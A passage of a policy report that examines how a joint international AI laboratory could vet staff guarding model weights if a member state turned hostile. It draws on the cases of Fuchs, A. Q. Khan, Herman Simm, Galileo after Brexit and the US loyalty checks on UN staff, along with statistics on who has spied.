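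Fuchs joined the British atomic project in Birmingham in May 1941. MI5 had some doubts about him, but the authorities let him work because the project badly needed theoretical physicists. Within months he was giving information to Soviet military intelligence. He became a British subject in 1942.

Britain and the United States agreed in August 1943 to pool their atomic work. That December Fuchs went to New York with a group of British scientists, and in August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the American laboratory in New Mexico that was designing the bomb. Leslie Groves, the American general in charge, asked Britain to confirm that it had investigated its people. Britain said it had, and Groves accepted this without investigating Fuchs himself. Britain did not pass on the reports about Fuchs's politics.

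In 1945 Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, including its materials, its dimensions and how explosives would compress its core. He handed over much of this in June, about six weeks before the first test. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Historians disagree about how much time he saved the Soviet Union, but estimates of one or two years are common.

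Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. MI5 looked into him again and found nothing that stopped him from staying. In 1949 American codebreakers identified him from partly deciphered wartime Soviet telegrams. Britain could not use the telegrams in court without revealing that the Americans could read them, so it needed a confession. MI5's interrogator obtained one in January 1950, and on 1 March a court sentenced Fuchs to 14 years in prison, the maximum for his offence.

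His arrest made it harder for Britain to regain American atomic secrets. Congress had cut off most of the sharing in 1946, before anyone knew about him. The two governments were discussing closer cooperation again in 1949, and his arrest helped to end those talks. They did not restore full cooperation on weapons until 1958, although Britain's other atomic scientists had no part in the mistake.

Groves had no file of his own, and he did not know which doubts the British had set aside. A laboratory that records only the level and date of a clearance would be in much the same position. Fuchs's case also complicates the earlier advice to distrust records from a hostile home state, because Germany's information about him was correct. MI5 could not easily tell it from the Gestapo's false accusations.

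### A. Q. Khan and the subcontractor

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, in what became the Urenco consortium. They used centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that can produce fuel for reactors or, with further enrichment, material for bombs. In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. The Dutch authorities cleared him for work of limited sensitivity.

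FDO soon gave Khan much more access than that. He visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, and in late 1974 he spent 16 days there helping to translate German centrifuge designs into Dutch. India had tested a nuclear device in May of that year, and Khan had offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and reported him. FDO moved Khan away from centrifuge work in 1975, and that December he left for Pakistan and did not return.

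Khan went on to lead Pakistan's enrichment programme, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

Khan was cleared for the job his employer had described, but not for the work he went on to do. The Dutch had vetted him, yet some of the designs he saw were German. Each Urenco partner was therefore exposed to security failures at the other two partners' subcontractors.

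It is unclear whether better vetting in 1972 would have stopped A. Q. Khan, since he may not have planned to steal anything until India's nuclear test. A joint AI laboratory would need to repeat its checks when events abroad give staff a new reason to help their home state. It would also need to limit each account to the work its holder is cleared to do, so that a manager could not give a translator the most valuable files for a fortnight.

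### Herman Simm and the office that issued clearances

Herman Simm, a former Estonian police chief, joined the defence ministry in 1995, and Russia's foreign intelligence service recruited him at about the same time. He later ran the ministry's security department and Estonia's national security authority. His duties included protecting NATO's classified documents and overseeing the clearances of the Estonians who read them.

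Estonia joined NATO and the EU in 2004, which gave Simm access to the secrets of both. He passed documents to a Russian officer who posed as a Portuguese businessman. Estonian officers arrested him in September 2008, and in February 2009 a court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison for treason.

The other allies had not vetted Simm because they accepted each other's clearances, including Estonia's. A spy who can read vetting files can also help recruit others. Simm could have told Russia which Estonian officials had relatives in Russia, debts or affairs, though it is not publicly known whether he did.

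ESA tries to reduce this risk by inspecting how its members protect classified information. But a national authority can ask ESA not to share the report on its inspection with the other members if it explains why in writing, so the members most in need of a warning might never receive one. Inspectors also mostly look at procedures, which a careful spy like Simm has good reason to keep in order.

### When the vetting state turns hostile

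Britain, the Netherlands and Estonia all had some interest in finding out what had gone wrong, whereas a hostile vetting state would have an interest in hiding it. No organisation seems to have faced this situation with large numbers of cleared staff, but the existing rules show where problems would start.

It is unclear what happens to clearances the departing state has already issued. The ESA and Commission rules both require a clearance to come from a member state's authority, but neither set of personnel rules automatically ends existing clearances when a member leaves. A Commission authorisation can have up to five years left, and an ESA clearance for Secret information up to ten. Read literally, the rules could let an employee keep access to classified information for years based on a hostile government's vetting.

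Renewal is hardly safer. If a state has not reported any problem within two months of a renewal request, the Commission may extend the authorisation for up to a year. If the state still has not given its opinion when the extension ends, the Commission moves the person to duties that need no authorisation. This rule preserves the person's job and limits how long silence counts as approval. But a hostile state could keep its people in place for up to another year by not answering, or for longer by vouching for a spy.

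A notice period makes the problem worse because a state serving out its notice is still a member, so its security authority would keep all its powers until it left. The Commission's rules require it to withdraw a person's authorisation if their national authority withdraws its approval and confirms its reasons. The departing state could use this power to remove a critic from the laboratory while leaving its own informants in place. States have used vetting against their own citizens abroad before, as when the United States investigated Americans on the UN's staff in the 1950s.

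The organisation is also supposed to share what it learns. The Commission has to tell the national authority when it learns that somebody with an authorisation poses a security risk, and ESA has to pass on relevant information about people who apply for a clearance. These rules normally help to protect staff, but they could expose someone like Dana, the hypothetical engineer who reported a former classmate's suspicious job offer. If the security office treated the offer as a sign that she was at risk, rules like the Commission's could oblige it to inform her home state, whose own agents might have sent the classmate. The hostile service would then learn that she had refused to cooperate.

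The departing state would also keep its vetting files. It would already know where Dana's parents live, but her form might also cover debts in the host state, past drug use and the names of friends. In 2015 the United States disclosed that hackers had stolen records from background investigations of about 21.5 million people, and American officials suspected China. A departing state would have such records without stealing them, because the laboratory had sent it the forms. It might also have information about other members' citizens, since under ESA's rules states help to check people who live on their territory.

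### Galileo after Brexit

Britain's exit from the EU is the closest example of a vetting state leaving a secret programme, although Britain remained friendly. Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has an open signal and an encrypted one for governments, armed forces and emergency services. British companies built navigation equipment for the satellites and helped develop the system's security, and Britain hosted a backup security centre at Swanwick in southern England.

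Britain gave notice of withdrawal in March 2017, and in January 2018 the EU decided to move Galileo's backup centre to Spain. The Commission also warned the British government that giving sensitive information to a departing member could compromise the system's security for years. The head of Airbus's British space business told members of parliament that the company would have to move its Galileo ground-control work from Portsmouth to the continent to win the next contract.

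Britain objected that it had paid more than £1 billion towards Galileo and helped to design it, and that it was willing to sign a security agreement. The EU was prepared to negotiate British use of the encrypted signal, but not British involvement in its secure design. In November 2018 the prime minister, Theresa May, gave up on using the encrypted signal for defence and announced work on a British system. Her successor's government cancelled that project in 2020.

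The EU acted two years before Britain left on 31 January 2020, based on what Britain's legal position would be after departure. It did so without waiting for British clearances to lapse or accusing any British engineer of disloyalty. During the transition that followed Britain's departure, the withdrawal agreement let the EU deny Britain access to sensitive security information in programmes that would continue after it ended. The agreement also required Britain to keep protecting the classified information it already held.

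Britain also stayed in ESA, which manages much of Galileo's development for the EU. British staff there kept their national security authority and could still hold valid clearances. But a clearance only certifies that a person can be trusted with secrets of a given level, and the organisation that owns the information decides who needs to see it. A joint AI project would have the same power, so it could suspend access without first deciding whether anyone's clearance was still valid.

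A hostile departure would lack much of what made Britain's exit from Galileo manageable. Britain gave notice nearly three years before it left the EU, its officials had good reasons to keep old secrets, and nobody had to worry that the British government would use its vetting files to blackmail British engineers. The two sides also agreed new rules for exchanging classified information in December 2020.

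### Who could take over the vetting

ESA has a way to clear staff whose own state cannot vet them. It sends the clearance request for a citizen of a non-member state to the member state that hosts the facility where the person works, as far as that state's law allows. After a member state left, the same rule would give its nationals a new vetting authority. An AI laboratory could adopt this rule and apply it from the day a member gives notice of withdrawal, or from a vote by the other members if the hostile state refuses to leave.

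The host's investigators would still struggle to get records from the departing state, as they would in any individual assessment. Host vetting can fail, as it did when the Netherlands, in effect the host state, vetted Khan. The rule also gives the host more power. In a laboratory with one site, a single government would decide which of the departing state's citizens kept their access, and it might favour people whom its own companies wanted to hire. The council could have several members each vet a share of the staff.

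Re-vetting also takes time. ESA can give a staff member temporary access for up to six months while an investigation continues, but not to Top Secret information. It also has to consult the authority of the person's own member state, which would be pointless if that state were hostile. Model weights would probably have the highest classification, so staff waiting for a new clearance would likely lose access to them.

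Joint vetting from the start would avoid much of the rush to re-clear staff when a state leaves. Each person would need one clearance from their own state and another from a second member state chosen by the laboratory. If their own state left, they would still have a valid clearance from the other. A second investigator might also have asked about Fuchs's politics, although the United States might not have found more than MI5 did.

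Joint vetting would roughly double the work, because each person would be investigated twice, and small members might not have enough trained investigators. Governments may also refuse to let a foreign service question their citizens about money and family, since any intelligence service, even a friendly one, could use the answers. These objections matter less if few people can access the weights. If only 40 of a laboratory's 1,000 staff can copy them, joint vetting needs 40 extra investigations at first, with repeats every few years.

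The project could instead run its own vetting office, staffed from several member states. The office would keep the questionnaires on site and send each state only the questions it needed to answer from its records. No state would then hold the full file on its own citizens, which would limit what it could later use against them. ESA already pays an outside company for basic screening of new staff, according to the vacancy notice, so an organisation can do some screening without a national service.

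But the office would still need governments to search police and intelligence records, and its own staff would come from the member states. A spy like Simm in the office could read files on the citizens of every member state instead of only one. The laboratory could limit the damage by keeping the files in separate parts and requiring two officers of different nationalities to open one.

A project could prepare for a dispute with little effort. With employees' consent, it could keep its own copies of their vetting questionnaires so that a new investigator would not have to start from scratch. Its founding rules could state that a hostile member loses its vetting role at once, that the security office stops reporting to that member, and that clearances the member granted expire within a few months unless another member confirms them. Members would have to agree to these rules while still on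 good terms, and some might refuse because the rules could one day apply to them.

None of these measures recovers information that a departing state has already collected. The laboratory can at least ask its staff what they put on their forms, warn them that their government may use it, and promise not to punish anyone who reports an approach. The promise matters because Dana may be reluctant to admit that her home state knows about an old debt if she expects to lose her job for it.

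## How the United States investigated American staff at the United Nations

From 1953 until at least 1984, the United States vetted its own citizens who worked for the United Nations, an organisation it shared with the Soviet Union. The United States did not plan to leave, and the UN had few secrets worth stealing, so the case differs from that of a hostile state leaving an AI laboratory. But it is probably the best-documented example of a member state investigating its own citizens on a shared staff, because the people it investigated repeatedly went to court.

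### The dismissals of 1952

The checks began in 1949, when Trygve Lie, the Norwegian who was the UN's first Secretary-General, secretly agreed that the State Department would tell him which American staff and applicants it distrusted.

In 1952 a federal grand jury in New York and the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee questioned American employees of the UN about communism and espionage. Some refused to answer, citing the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from being forced to testify against themselves. In December the grand jury reported that a large group of disloyal Americans had got into the UN, but it indicted none of them.

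Lie was unsure whether he could dismiss staff for disloyalty to a member state. He asked an American, a British and a Belgian lawyer for advice, and they reported on 29 November. Widener's *U.N. Judgment Day*, a 1953 pamphlet for an alliance of American patriotic societies, quotes a newspaper's summary of their report. They thought the UN should dismiss active members of the American Communist Party, anyone likely to be subversive, and anyone who refused to answer questions for fear of self-incrimination. They also thought the United States, as host country, could object to foreign staff, except those from the Soviet bloc. Under this advice, an American could lose a job for belonging to a Communist party, although membership was normal for Soviet staff.

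The lawyers reasoned that nobody could properly claim the Fifth Amendment without believing that a truthful answer would be evidence of a crime. But some witnesses may have kept silent to protect friends, because the US Supreme Court had held in 1951 that a witness who admitted a role in the Communist Party could then be made to name other people.

Lie announced on 5 December that he would base his personnel policy on the lawyers' report, and the same day he dismissed a group of American staff. They included Alexander Svenchansky of the radio division, whose appeal the United Nations Administrative Tribunal decided in *Judgement No. 30*. Lie paid indemnities to those with permanent contracts, although the staff regulations forbade this in cases of serious misconduct. Widener was outraged, but she had a good question. She asked why the UN would pay these people if they were guilty, and whether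 it really thought they were guilty if it was right to pay them.

### Executive Order 10422, step by step

President Truman replaced the private arrangement with a formal one on 9 January 1953, shortly before he left office. The original text, on the Truman Library's *Executive Order 10422* page, sets out this procedure:

1. The Secretary-General sent the Secretary of State the name of every American employee and of every American the UN was considering for a job.
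2. The Civil Service Commission searched the files of the FBI, military intelligence, congressional committees and local police. It also asked schools, former employers and referees about the person.
3. The FBI carried out a full field investigation of everyone on the internationally recruited staff. It investigated other people only if the first search had found something against them.
4. If the FBI's report contained adverse information, a loyalty board offered the person a hearing and a right of appeal.
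5. The board decided whether the evidence left "a reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty to the American government. The Secretary of State passed its opinion to the Secretary-General, with as many of the reasons as secrecy allowed.

In June 1953 President Eisenhower gave the hearings to the new International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board. The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953), as amended, required the board to have at least three members, all federal officials. The person under investigation received a written statement of the allegations, could bring a lawyer and witnesses, and could question any witness who testified against them. But the board could withhold anything that affected national security and could base its decision on evidence the person never saw.

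The test concerned loyalty to the American government, not to the UN. Officials could consider espionage and sabotage, but also whether the person had advocated revolution or had a "sympathetic association" with any organisation on the Attorney General's list of subversive groups. Someone who had served the UN faithfully for years could therefore fail, while an official who secretly favoured American interests, in breach of Article 100 of the UN Charter, could pass.

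Lie let the FBI work inside the UN's headquarters, where agents fingerprinted American staff. Hammarskjöld, who succeeded him in April 1953, ordered the FBI out of the building that November. He still accepted information from the investigations, and the Americans continued to fill in the forms.

### What "advisory" meant

The board's opinions were officially only advice to the Secretary-General, but American officials wanted them to help him remove American staff. *Transmission of Information under Executive Orders 10422 and 10459*, a State Department memorandum by Franklin, describes a meeting with the new board on 5 August 1953. George Ingram, who ran the department's office of international administration, explained that UN tribunals had made it hard to dismiss staff, so evidence of subversion or "extreme political activity" would help the Secretary-General in "getting rid of undesirable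 Americans".

Ingram distinguished between employees and applicants. Because an employee could appeal to a tribunal, the board decided to withhold its findings until they were unlikely to change. For applicants, it would pass on adverse information early. Ingram observed that the Secretary-General might then stop the investigation and choose someone else, so an applicant could lose the post before any hearing.

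The board showed some restraint. If favourable evidence outweighed the bad, it would send the UN only a clearance, without the allegations. The State Department declined to help the board choose what to send because the department wanted to remain "merely a channel", although Ingram had just spent part of the meeting explaining what would be useful.

### What the courts made the UN pay

Twenty-one of the dismissed Americans appealed to the UN's administrative tribunal. On 21 August 1953 it ruled for eleven of them and against ten, according to Hammarskjöld's report to the General Assembly that November (United Nations, 1953).

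The United Nations Administrative Tribunal (1953) declined to decide whether an agreement between the Secretary-General and a member state was compatible with the Charter, whatever its influence on a dismissal. It considered only the staff regulations and rules, which made the type of contract very important. According to Widener, the ten staff members who lost their cases had temporary contracts, which the Secretary-General could end at his discretion if he thought it in the UN's interest.

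The regulations gave a complete list of grounds for dismissing permanent staff, and disloyalty to a government was not among them. Lie could not call a refusal to testify "unsatisfactory service", because it had nothing to do with the person's work. He also could not treat it as misconduct without going through the disciplinary procedure.

Seven of the eleven staff members who won their cases received money, from $6,000 to $40,000 each according to a report that Widener quotes. The tribunal ordered the UN to reinstate the other four. Hammarskjöld refused, as the tribunal's statute allowed, so on 13 October the tribunal awarded them compensation instead. The United Nations Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 39* (1953) deals with the return to the tribunal of one of the four, a permanent employee named Eldridge. Compensation for all eleven totaled $179,420, an average of about $16,300.

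Several governments, led by the United States, did not want to pay the compensation. In December 1953 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice in The Hague whether it could refuse. According to the summary of the Court's *Effects of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the judges ruled by nine votes to three on 13 July 1954 that the Assembly had no right to refuse on any grounds.

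The judges reasoned that the Assembly had set up a real court whose judgments were final. Lie had signed the employment contracts on behalf of the whole UN, so judgments about them bound the whole UN, including the Assembly. The Assembly could not use its power over the budget to refuse payment, because it had to pay debts that the UN already owed. The League of Nations had declined to pay some awards to its former staff in 1946, but the judges refused to follow that example because the League's circumstances had been quite different.

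The Assembly paid the staff who had won their cases under the old rules, but it had already reduced staff protections, making such cases harder to win. Hammarskjöld had asked it to widen the grounds for ending permanent appointments and to ban political activity, apart from voting, unless his staff rules allowed it. He insisted that his proposals had nothing to do with any particular country. In December 1953 the Assembly approved a version of his proposals and normally limited compensation to two years' salary.

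### The Americans at UNESCO who refused to be vetted

The next cases came from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture in Paris, where some American employees refused to cooperate with the loyalty board in 1954. UNESCO's Director-General, Luther Evans, who was also American, did not renew their fixed-term contracts. He had offered renewal to staff who met UNESCO's standards, but he took the refusal to cooperate as a reason to doubt these employees' integrity.

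Four of them took UNESCO to the ILO's tribunal in Geneva. The tribunal ruled for Leff, Duberg and Wilcox on 26 April 1955 and for Bernstein on 29 October, according to *Judgments of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labor Organization*. It accepted that a director-general has wide freedom over whether to renew a contract, but held that he must use it in the organisation's interest, which does not include helping a member state carry out its own policy towards its citizens. Staff could therefore refuse to answer their government's board without casting doubt on their integrity as international officials.

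UNESCO's Executive Board challenged the judgments, arguing that the tribunal had no power over a decision not to renew a contract. The International Court of Justice rejected this in *Judgments of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation* (23 October 1956). It held that the tribunal had jurisdiction because the employees had a serious argument that UNESCO had promised them renewal. The Court did not decide whether the tribunal had been right about the loyalty board.

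An AI laboratory could not copy the UNESCO rule unchanged, because it has its own reason to want staff vetted. If its contracts required a clearance, an employee who refused to cooperate would be breaking a promise to the laboratory, a promise the UNESCO staff had never made. The judgments would still matter if a member state demanded checks that the contract did not mention.

### The case for the investigations

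Defenders of the programme could point to real espionage. In March 1949 the FBI arrested Valentin Gubitchev, a Soviet engineer on the UN's staff, together with Judith Coplon, an American Justice Department analyst who was carrying secret papers for him. Elizabeth Bentley, a former courier for Soviet intelligence, had named Frank Coe, an American who was secretary of the International Monetary Fund until December 1952, as one of its sources. He denied it, but later refused to answer the Senate's questions and eventually moved to China. By the end of 1952, Alger Hiss, who had presided over the secretariat of the conference that founded the UN, was in prison for lying about passing documents to a Soviet agent.

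As the host country, the United States also lacked a control that other governments had. They could keep a suspect citizen away from New York by withholding a passport, as Widener notes, but an American needed no passport to work there. Other governments also checked their citizens. When the General Assembly met in Paris in 1948 and 1951, the UN hired several hundred French people temporarily and had the French authorities check each of them first. Hammarskjöld reported in 1953 that governments other than the United States had sent him information about their citizens.

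Money was also a factor. The United States paid 35.12% of the UN's regular budget, and Congress might well have cut that contribution if voters had come to think the organisation sheltered spies. The remaining members of an AI project would have much the same financial power over its director-general. The order was also fairer than the secret arrangement it replaced, since at least some people now learned the allegations against them and could respond.

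These are good arguments for some kind of check, but weaker ones for the American programme. Gubitchev was a Soviet citizen, so a loyalty test for Americans would not have applied to him. An informant had accused Coe years before the order existed. A questionnaire and a file search might have turned up his name again, but the FBI already had it.

### Over 3,000 people and no known spy

The programme covered over 3,000 Americans working for international organisations, according to a 1956 report by New York City's bar association cited in Rackow's *The Federal Loyalty Program* (1961). By November 1953, ten months after Truman's order, Hammarskjöld had received no findings of "reasonable doubt". About ten years later, a witness told a congressional committee that the UN had dismissed only one person on loyalty grounds. The programme does not seem to have caught any spies.

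Dismissals were few, but they were only part of the investigations' effect. The same witness said that "in many instances" organisations had decided not to select an applicant because of what the investigation found. These applicants had no contract and usually no tribunal to appeal to, and there is no published count of them. Some real spies may also have decided not to apply, and nobody could count them either.

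The UN did not put Americans on its payroll until their investigations were over. Other UN agencies worked similarly, so American officials could block an appointment by not finishing the investigation. The ILO tribunal later condemned the IAEA for requiring candidates to have their government's endorsement, but American applicants had faced nearly the same requirement for decades.

### The doctor and the farmer

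In 1970 David Ozonoff, an American doctor, applied for a six-month job writing a study for the World Health Organization (WHO). The FBI investigated him fully, the State Department made inquiries abroad, and the government cleared him several months later. When he wanted to work for WHO again, it would not consider him without a new clearance, so he sued.

Judge Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in the First Circuit's appeal judgment, *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), that the order violated the right to free speech. It let officials count "advocacy" of revolution or sedition against an applicant without defining those words, so a careful applicant would avoid voicing even lawful opinions that officials might hold against them.

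The government replied that the president has special powers in foreign affairs and that the board only gave advice. Breyer thought the government's interest in Ozonoff was weaker than its interest in a worker at a defence plant, because Ozonoff wanted to fight disease and would not represent the United States. He also saw nothing to suggest that international organisations routinely ignored the board's advice. The court limited its ruling to people applying to WHO. It did not decide whether a president could order such investigations at all, although the lower court had said he could not.

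William Hinton farmed in Pennsylvania and wrote books about China. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization hired him in 1980, 1981 and 1982 to advise on grasslands in Inner Mongolia, and the United States cleared him each time. In 1983 his clearance did not arrive and he lost the appointment. He went back to the project as an employee of the Chinese government. The clearance came on 5 April 1984, after about 20 months. By then he had sued, and the judge had met the parties eight days earlier.

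In *Hinton v. Devine* (1986), Judge Troutman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania struck down the whole order and barred the government from enforcing it. He found almost every item on its list too vague and wrote that officials could change the meaning of "loyalty" from case to case. He also called the right to a hearing a "sham" because officials could send adverse information to an employer before the person it concerned knew about it.

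The government's own argument probably did the most damage. Its lawyers described Americans at international organisations as "de facto" representatives of the United States. They worried that the UN might put someone like Hinton on a team meant to balance member states' interests and assume he spoke for American ones. Troutman concluded that the government was using loyalty to mean political orthodoxy. The argument also contradicted a basic rule the United States had helped to write, that UN staff do not represent their governments.

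The order may never have been formally revoked. The Office of the Federal Register lists amendments up to 1978 and no revocation, and PolicyRisk, a website that summarises regulations, describes the order as "nominally operative" in 2026. This is weak evidence that anybody still uses the order, and Troutman's ruling barred its enforcement. It is unclear exactly when the screening stopped.

### Designing a check that one member cannot misuse

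Neither judge ruled out vetting. Both relied on a 1967 Supreme Court decision that Congress could not ban every member of certain communist organisations from every job in a defence plant, because some of those jobs were not sensitive. Someone with access to model weights holds a far more sensitive post than a doctor at WHO. Vetting only people in such sensitive posts, and asking about their debts, contacts and handling of secrets, would avoid most of what the judges objected to. The current American clearance guidelines are much closer to this approach than Truman's order was.

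American officials vetted staff for loyalty to the United States, which in the early 1950s partly meant agreement with its politics. They might have had no objection to an American who passed UN documents to the CIA. If a member of an AI project turned hostile, its own loyalty board could, like Truman's, test staff for loyalty to that state, and would then clear its most reliable informants.

A project could write the questions itself and show the employee any information a member sent at the same time as the director-general received it. That would have helped applicants in the 1950s, who could lose a job over allegations they never heard about.

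The project needs a separate rule for delays. Hinton waited 20 months for a favourable answer, and the agency treated the silence as a refusal. The European Commission can treat silence as approval for up to a year when a clearance is due for renewal, but that would be no safer where model weights are involved. The project could instead set a deadline and hand the case to investigators from another member if it passes without an answer.

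## Whether nationality predicts who leaks

Supporters of exclusion would have a laboratory investigate the departing state's citizens first, and the published figures partly back this up. In the United States, the authorities have caught people born in China, Iran or Russia spying at many times the rate of native-born Americans. But a large share of those who spied for these countries came from elsewhere, and almost none of the people born in them have been caught spying.

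All the counts include only spies who were caught and named, so the most careful ones are missing. The counts also come from the United States, which publishes more about its spy cases than most countries do.

### Americans who spied

The longest-running count comes from a research centre in the US Defense Department. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 Americans whose spying became public, divided into three groups by when they began spying. The groups are close enough in size to compare directly.

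| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Naturalised citizens | 15 | 12 | 23 |
| Known to have relatives abroad | 36 | 18 | 31 |
| Known to have business or social contacts abroad | 12 | 14 | 39 |
| Money was the only or main motive | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties were the only or main motive | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Coercion was the only or main motive | 5 | 0 | 0 |

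Naturalised citizens made up 34% of the latest group, but only about 3% of American citizens in 1990 and 7% in 2015. Part of the gap may come from a change in what counts as espionage, since the latest group includes more people who broke export laws or stole trade secrets, and 29 of the 67 had no security clearance when they began.

Herbig defines divided loyalties as putting another country or cause before the United States. In the latest group, this was at least part of the motive for 17 of the 23 naturalised citizens and 13 of the 44 native-born ones. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn would have passed a citizenship check, but they spied for Cuba for 30 years, without pay, because they admired its revolution.

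Money was the most common motive in all three groups, and people of any nationality can need money. Coercion had usually relied on threats to harm relatives in Eastern Europe or to expose someone as homosexual. It almost disappeared, which Herbig attributes to the fall of the Iron Curtain and wider acceptance of homosexuality.

The series covers only American citizens, so it cannot show how often foreign nationals spy, which is what the laboratory needs to know. It also covers only spies. Almost half of the latest group had relatives abroad, but without the same figure for their loyal colleagues, the series cannot show how much such ties add to the risk.

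A state can also work through other people after its citizens have been removed. Of the 62 people in the series who had no clearance when they began, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access. Tai Shen Kuo, a furniture importer in New Orleans, had come from Taiwan as a student and become an American citizen. He cultivated Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, for a contact in China and paid for Bergersen's gambling in Las Vegas. Bergersen thought his information was going to Taiwan. Kuo also paid James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer who later returned to a government job, $800 to $1,500 for each paper he wrote. If the Pentagon had barred every Chinese citizen, Bergersen and Fondren would still have had access.

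### Where spies were born and whom they served

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) is a broader count, covering anyone caught on American soil between 1990 and 2019, whatever their citizenship. The total was 1,485 people, 890 of them born abroad. Nowrasteh works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favours immigration.

More than half of the 1,485 people had broken the law on arms exports. About a third of these had supplied arms to people in Mexico, probably drug cartels, and such cases have little to do with leaks from a laboratory. Without the arms cases, 670 people remain, and 374 of them were born abroad. With those cases excluded, a foreign-born person's annual chance of being identified as a spy was about 1 in 5.3 million, against 1 in 25.8 million for a native-born American, so the foreign-born were about five times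 as likely to be caught.

The gap is much wider for some countries. The table leaves out the arms cases, and the comparison with native-born Americans is calculated from Nowrasteh's rates.

| Country | Yearly chance for a person born there | Compared with native-born Americans | Spies who served it | Spies born there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 in 614,000 | 42 times | 175 | 121 |
| Iran | 1 in 168,000 | 153 times | 85 | 60 |
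| Russia | 1 in 919,000 | 28 times | 35 | 19 |
| Cuba | 1 in 2.6 million | 10 times | 24 | 12 |

The last two columns show how many spies a ban on one nationality would miss. Even if every spy born in China worked for China, 54 of the 175 who spied for China were born elsewhere. For Russia the minimum is 16 of 35, and for Cuba it is half. The true numbers are probably higher, because Nowrasteh assumed that foreign-born spies worked for their country of birth unless something indicated otherwise.

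Ancestry does not seem to predict who spies. About 0.9% of the native-born spies were ethnically Chinese, compared with about 1.1% of the population. This partly supports the distinction between ties and origin in the American guidelines. However, Nowrasteh classed people by birthplace regardless of how long they had lived in the United States, so Tomas, the hypothetical engineer who left the departing state at four, would be in the same category as someone who arrived last year.

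The rates are rough. Nowrasteh divided the number of spies by the number of residents plus temporary visitors, and most visitors have no access to secrets. This makes countries that send many tourists look safer, and in his figures people born in Britain, France and Japan are less likely to spy than native-born Americans. It probably also understates the risk from long-term residents born in China. But Chinese immigrants are more likely than most Americans to work in science and engineering, where there are more secrets to steal, so some of the gap in spying rates may reflect their jobs.

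The number of spies prosecuted also depends on which spies the authorities look for. Nowrasteh lists 17 Chinese-born spies from 1990 to 2003 and 167 from 2004 to 2019. Chinese espionage may well have grown, but the effort to catch it grew too. He notes that American authorities rarely prosecuted Israeli spying in the mid-1990s, although they thought it significant. A count based on prosecutions will therefore make citizens of hostile states look worse than citizens of friendly ones.

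Some of the accused may also be innocent. Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, a study of Economic Espionage Act cases, estimates that as many as one in five Asian-Americans accused of spying may be innocent, compared with 11% of defendants with Western names. Kim notes that people not convicted of espionage may still have committed it, and that real differences in behaviour may explain some of the disparity in charges.

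Nowrasteh concluded that the risk did not justify a ban on immigration from China. A laboratory could accept all his figures and still reach a different conclusion about its own staff, because he was considering whether to exclude a whole country's people, while the laboratory would exclude perhaps a hundred to protect one very valuable file.

### Recent counts of technology theft

The newer lists cover only China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington lists 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Of the cases where CSIS could identify the actor and the aim, 54% sought commercial technology, and 46% involved hacking, which may not need an insider. CSIS states that nationality predicts espionage and ethnicity does not. Its list cannot support the claim about nationality, because it includes no spies from other countries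 for comparison.

Only 10% of the actors on its list were not Chinese, but that doesn't mean a ban on Chinese citizens would have stopped nearly all the cases. The list includes hackers who never left China, and no staffing rule could have stopped them. Nowrasteh counted only people on American soil, and 65 of his 276 spies for China, including the arms cases, were native-born Americans.

A committee of the US House of Representatives counted more than 60 Chinese espionage cases in the United States in the four years to February 2025, according to The Highland County Press' *'China Threat Snapshot' reveals 60-plus cases of espionage since 2021*. The count mixes theft of trade secrets with harassment of dissidents and obstruction of justice. It shows that Chinese espionage continues but gives little evidence about who leaks.

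Individual cases are more useful for understanding when people steal. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, distinguishes employees who take files when they leave, those who pass on information while they stay, and those who let somebody else in. Xiaorong You, a chemist at Coca-Cola, opened secret files on her computer in the month she left and photographed the screen, which bypassed the company's security controls. She also signed a false statement that she had kept nothing. At her next employer, Eastman Chemical, she uploaded trade secrets to her own online storage when she learned that the company planned to fire her. Her case is another reason to close people's accounts before telling them they will be dismissed.

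### The atomic spies

The wartime atomic project is a smaller sample, but it comes from a period when the hostile state was, officially, an ally.

| Person | Citizenship during the project | Work | State served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Nunn May | British | Physicist in Montreal | Soviet Union |
| Theodore Hall | American | Physicist at Los Alamos | Soviet Union |
| David Greenglass | American | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Soviet Union |
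| George Koval | American, and Soviet since the 1930s | Radiation safety at Oak Ridge and Dayton | Soviet Union |
| Bruno Pontecorvo | Italian, then British from 1948 | Physicist in Canada, later at Harwell | Unproven, but he moved to the Soviet Union in 1950 |

Klaus Fuchs, a German who became a British subject, fits the same pattern. A ban on Soviet citizens would have kept out only Koval, and only if someone had discovered his second citizenship. Koval was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932 and returned in 1940 as an agent of Soviet military intelligence. Asking where he had spent the 1930s might have exposed him.

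The table cannot show that nationality did not matter, because the project did not knowingly employ Soviet citizens. Moscow had to find spies among other people, and it did so because communism appealed to some scientists and soldiers in the West. A hostile state without such appeal might have to rely on money or, as Pakistan did with A. Q. Khan, on its own citizens.

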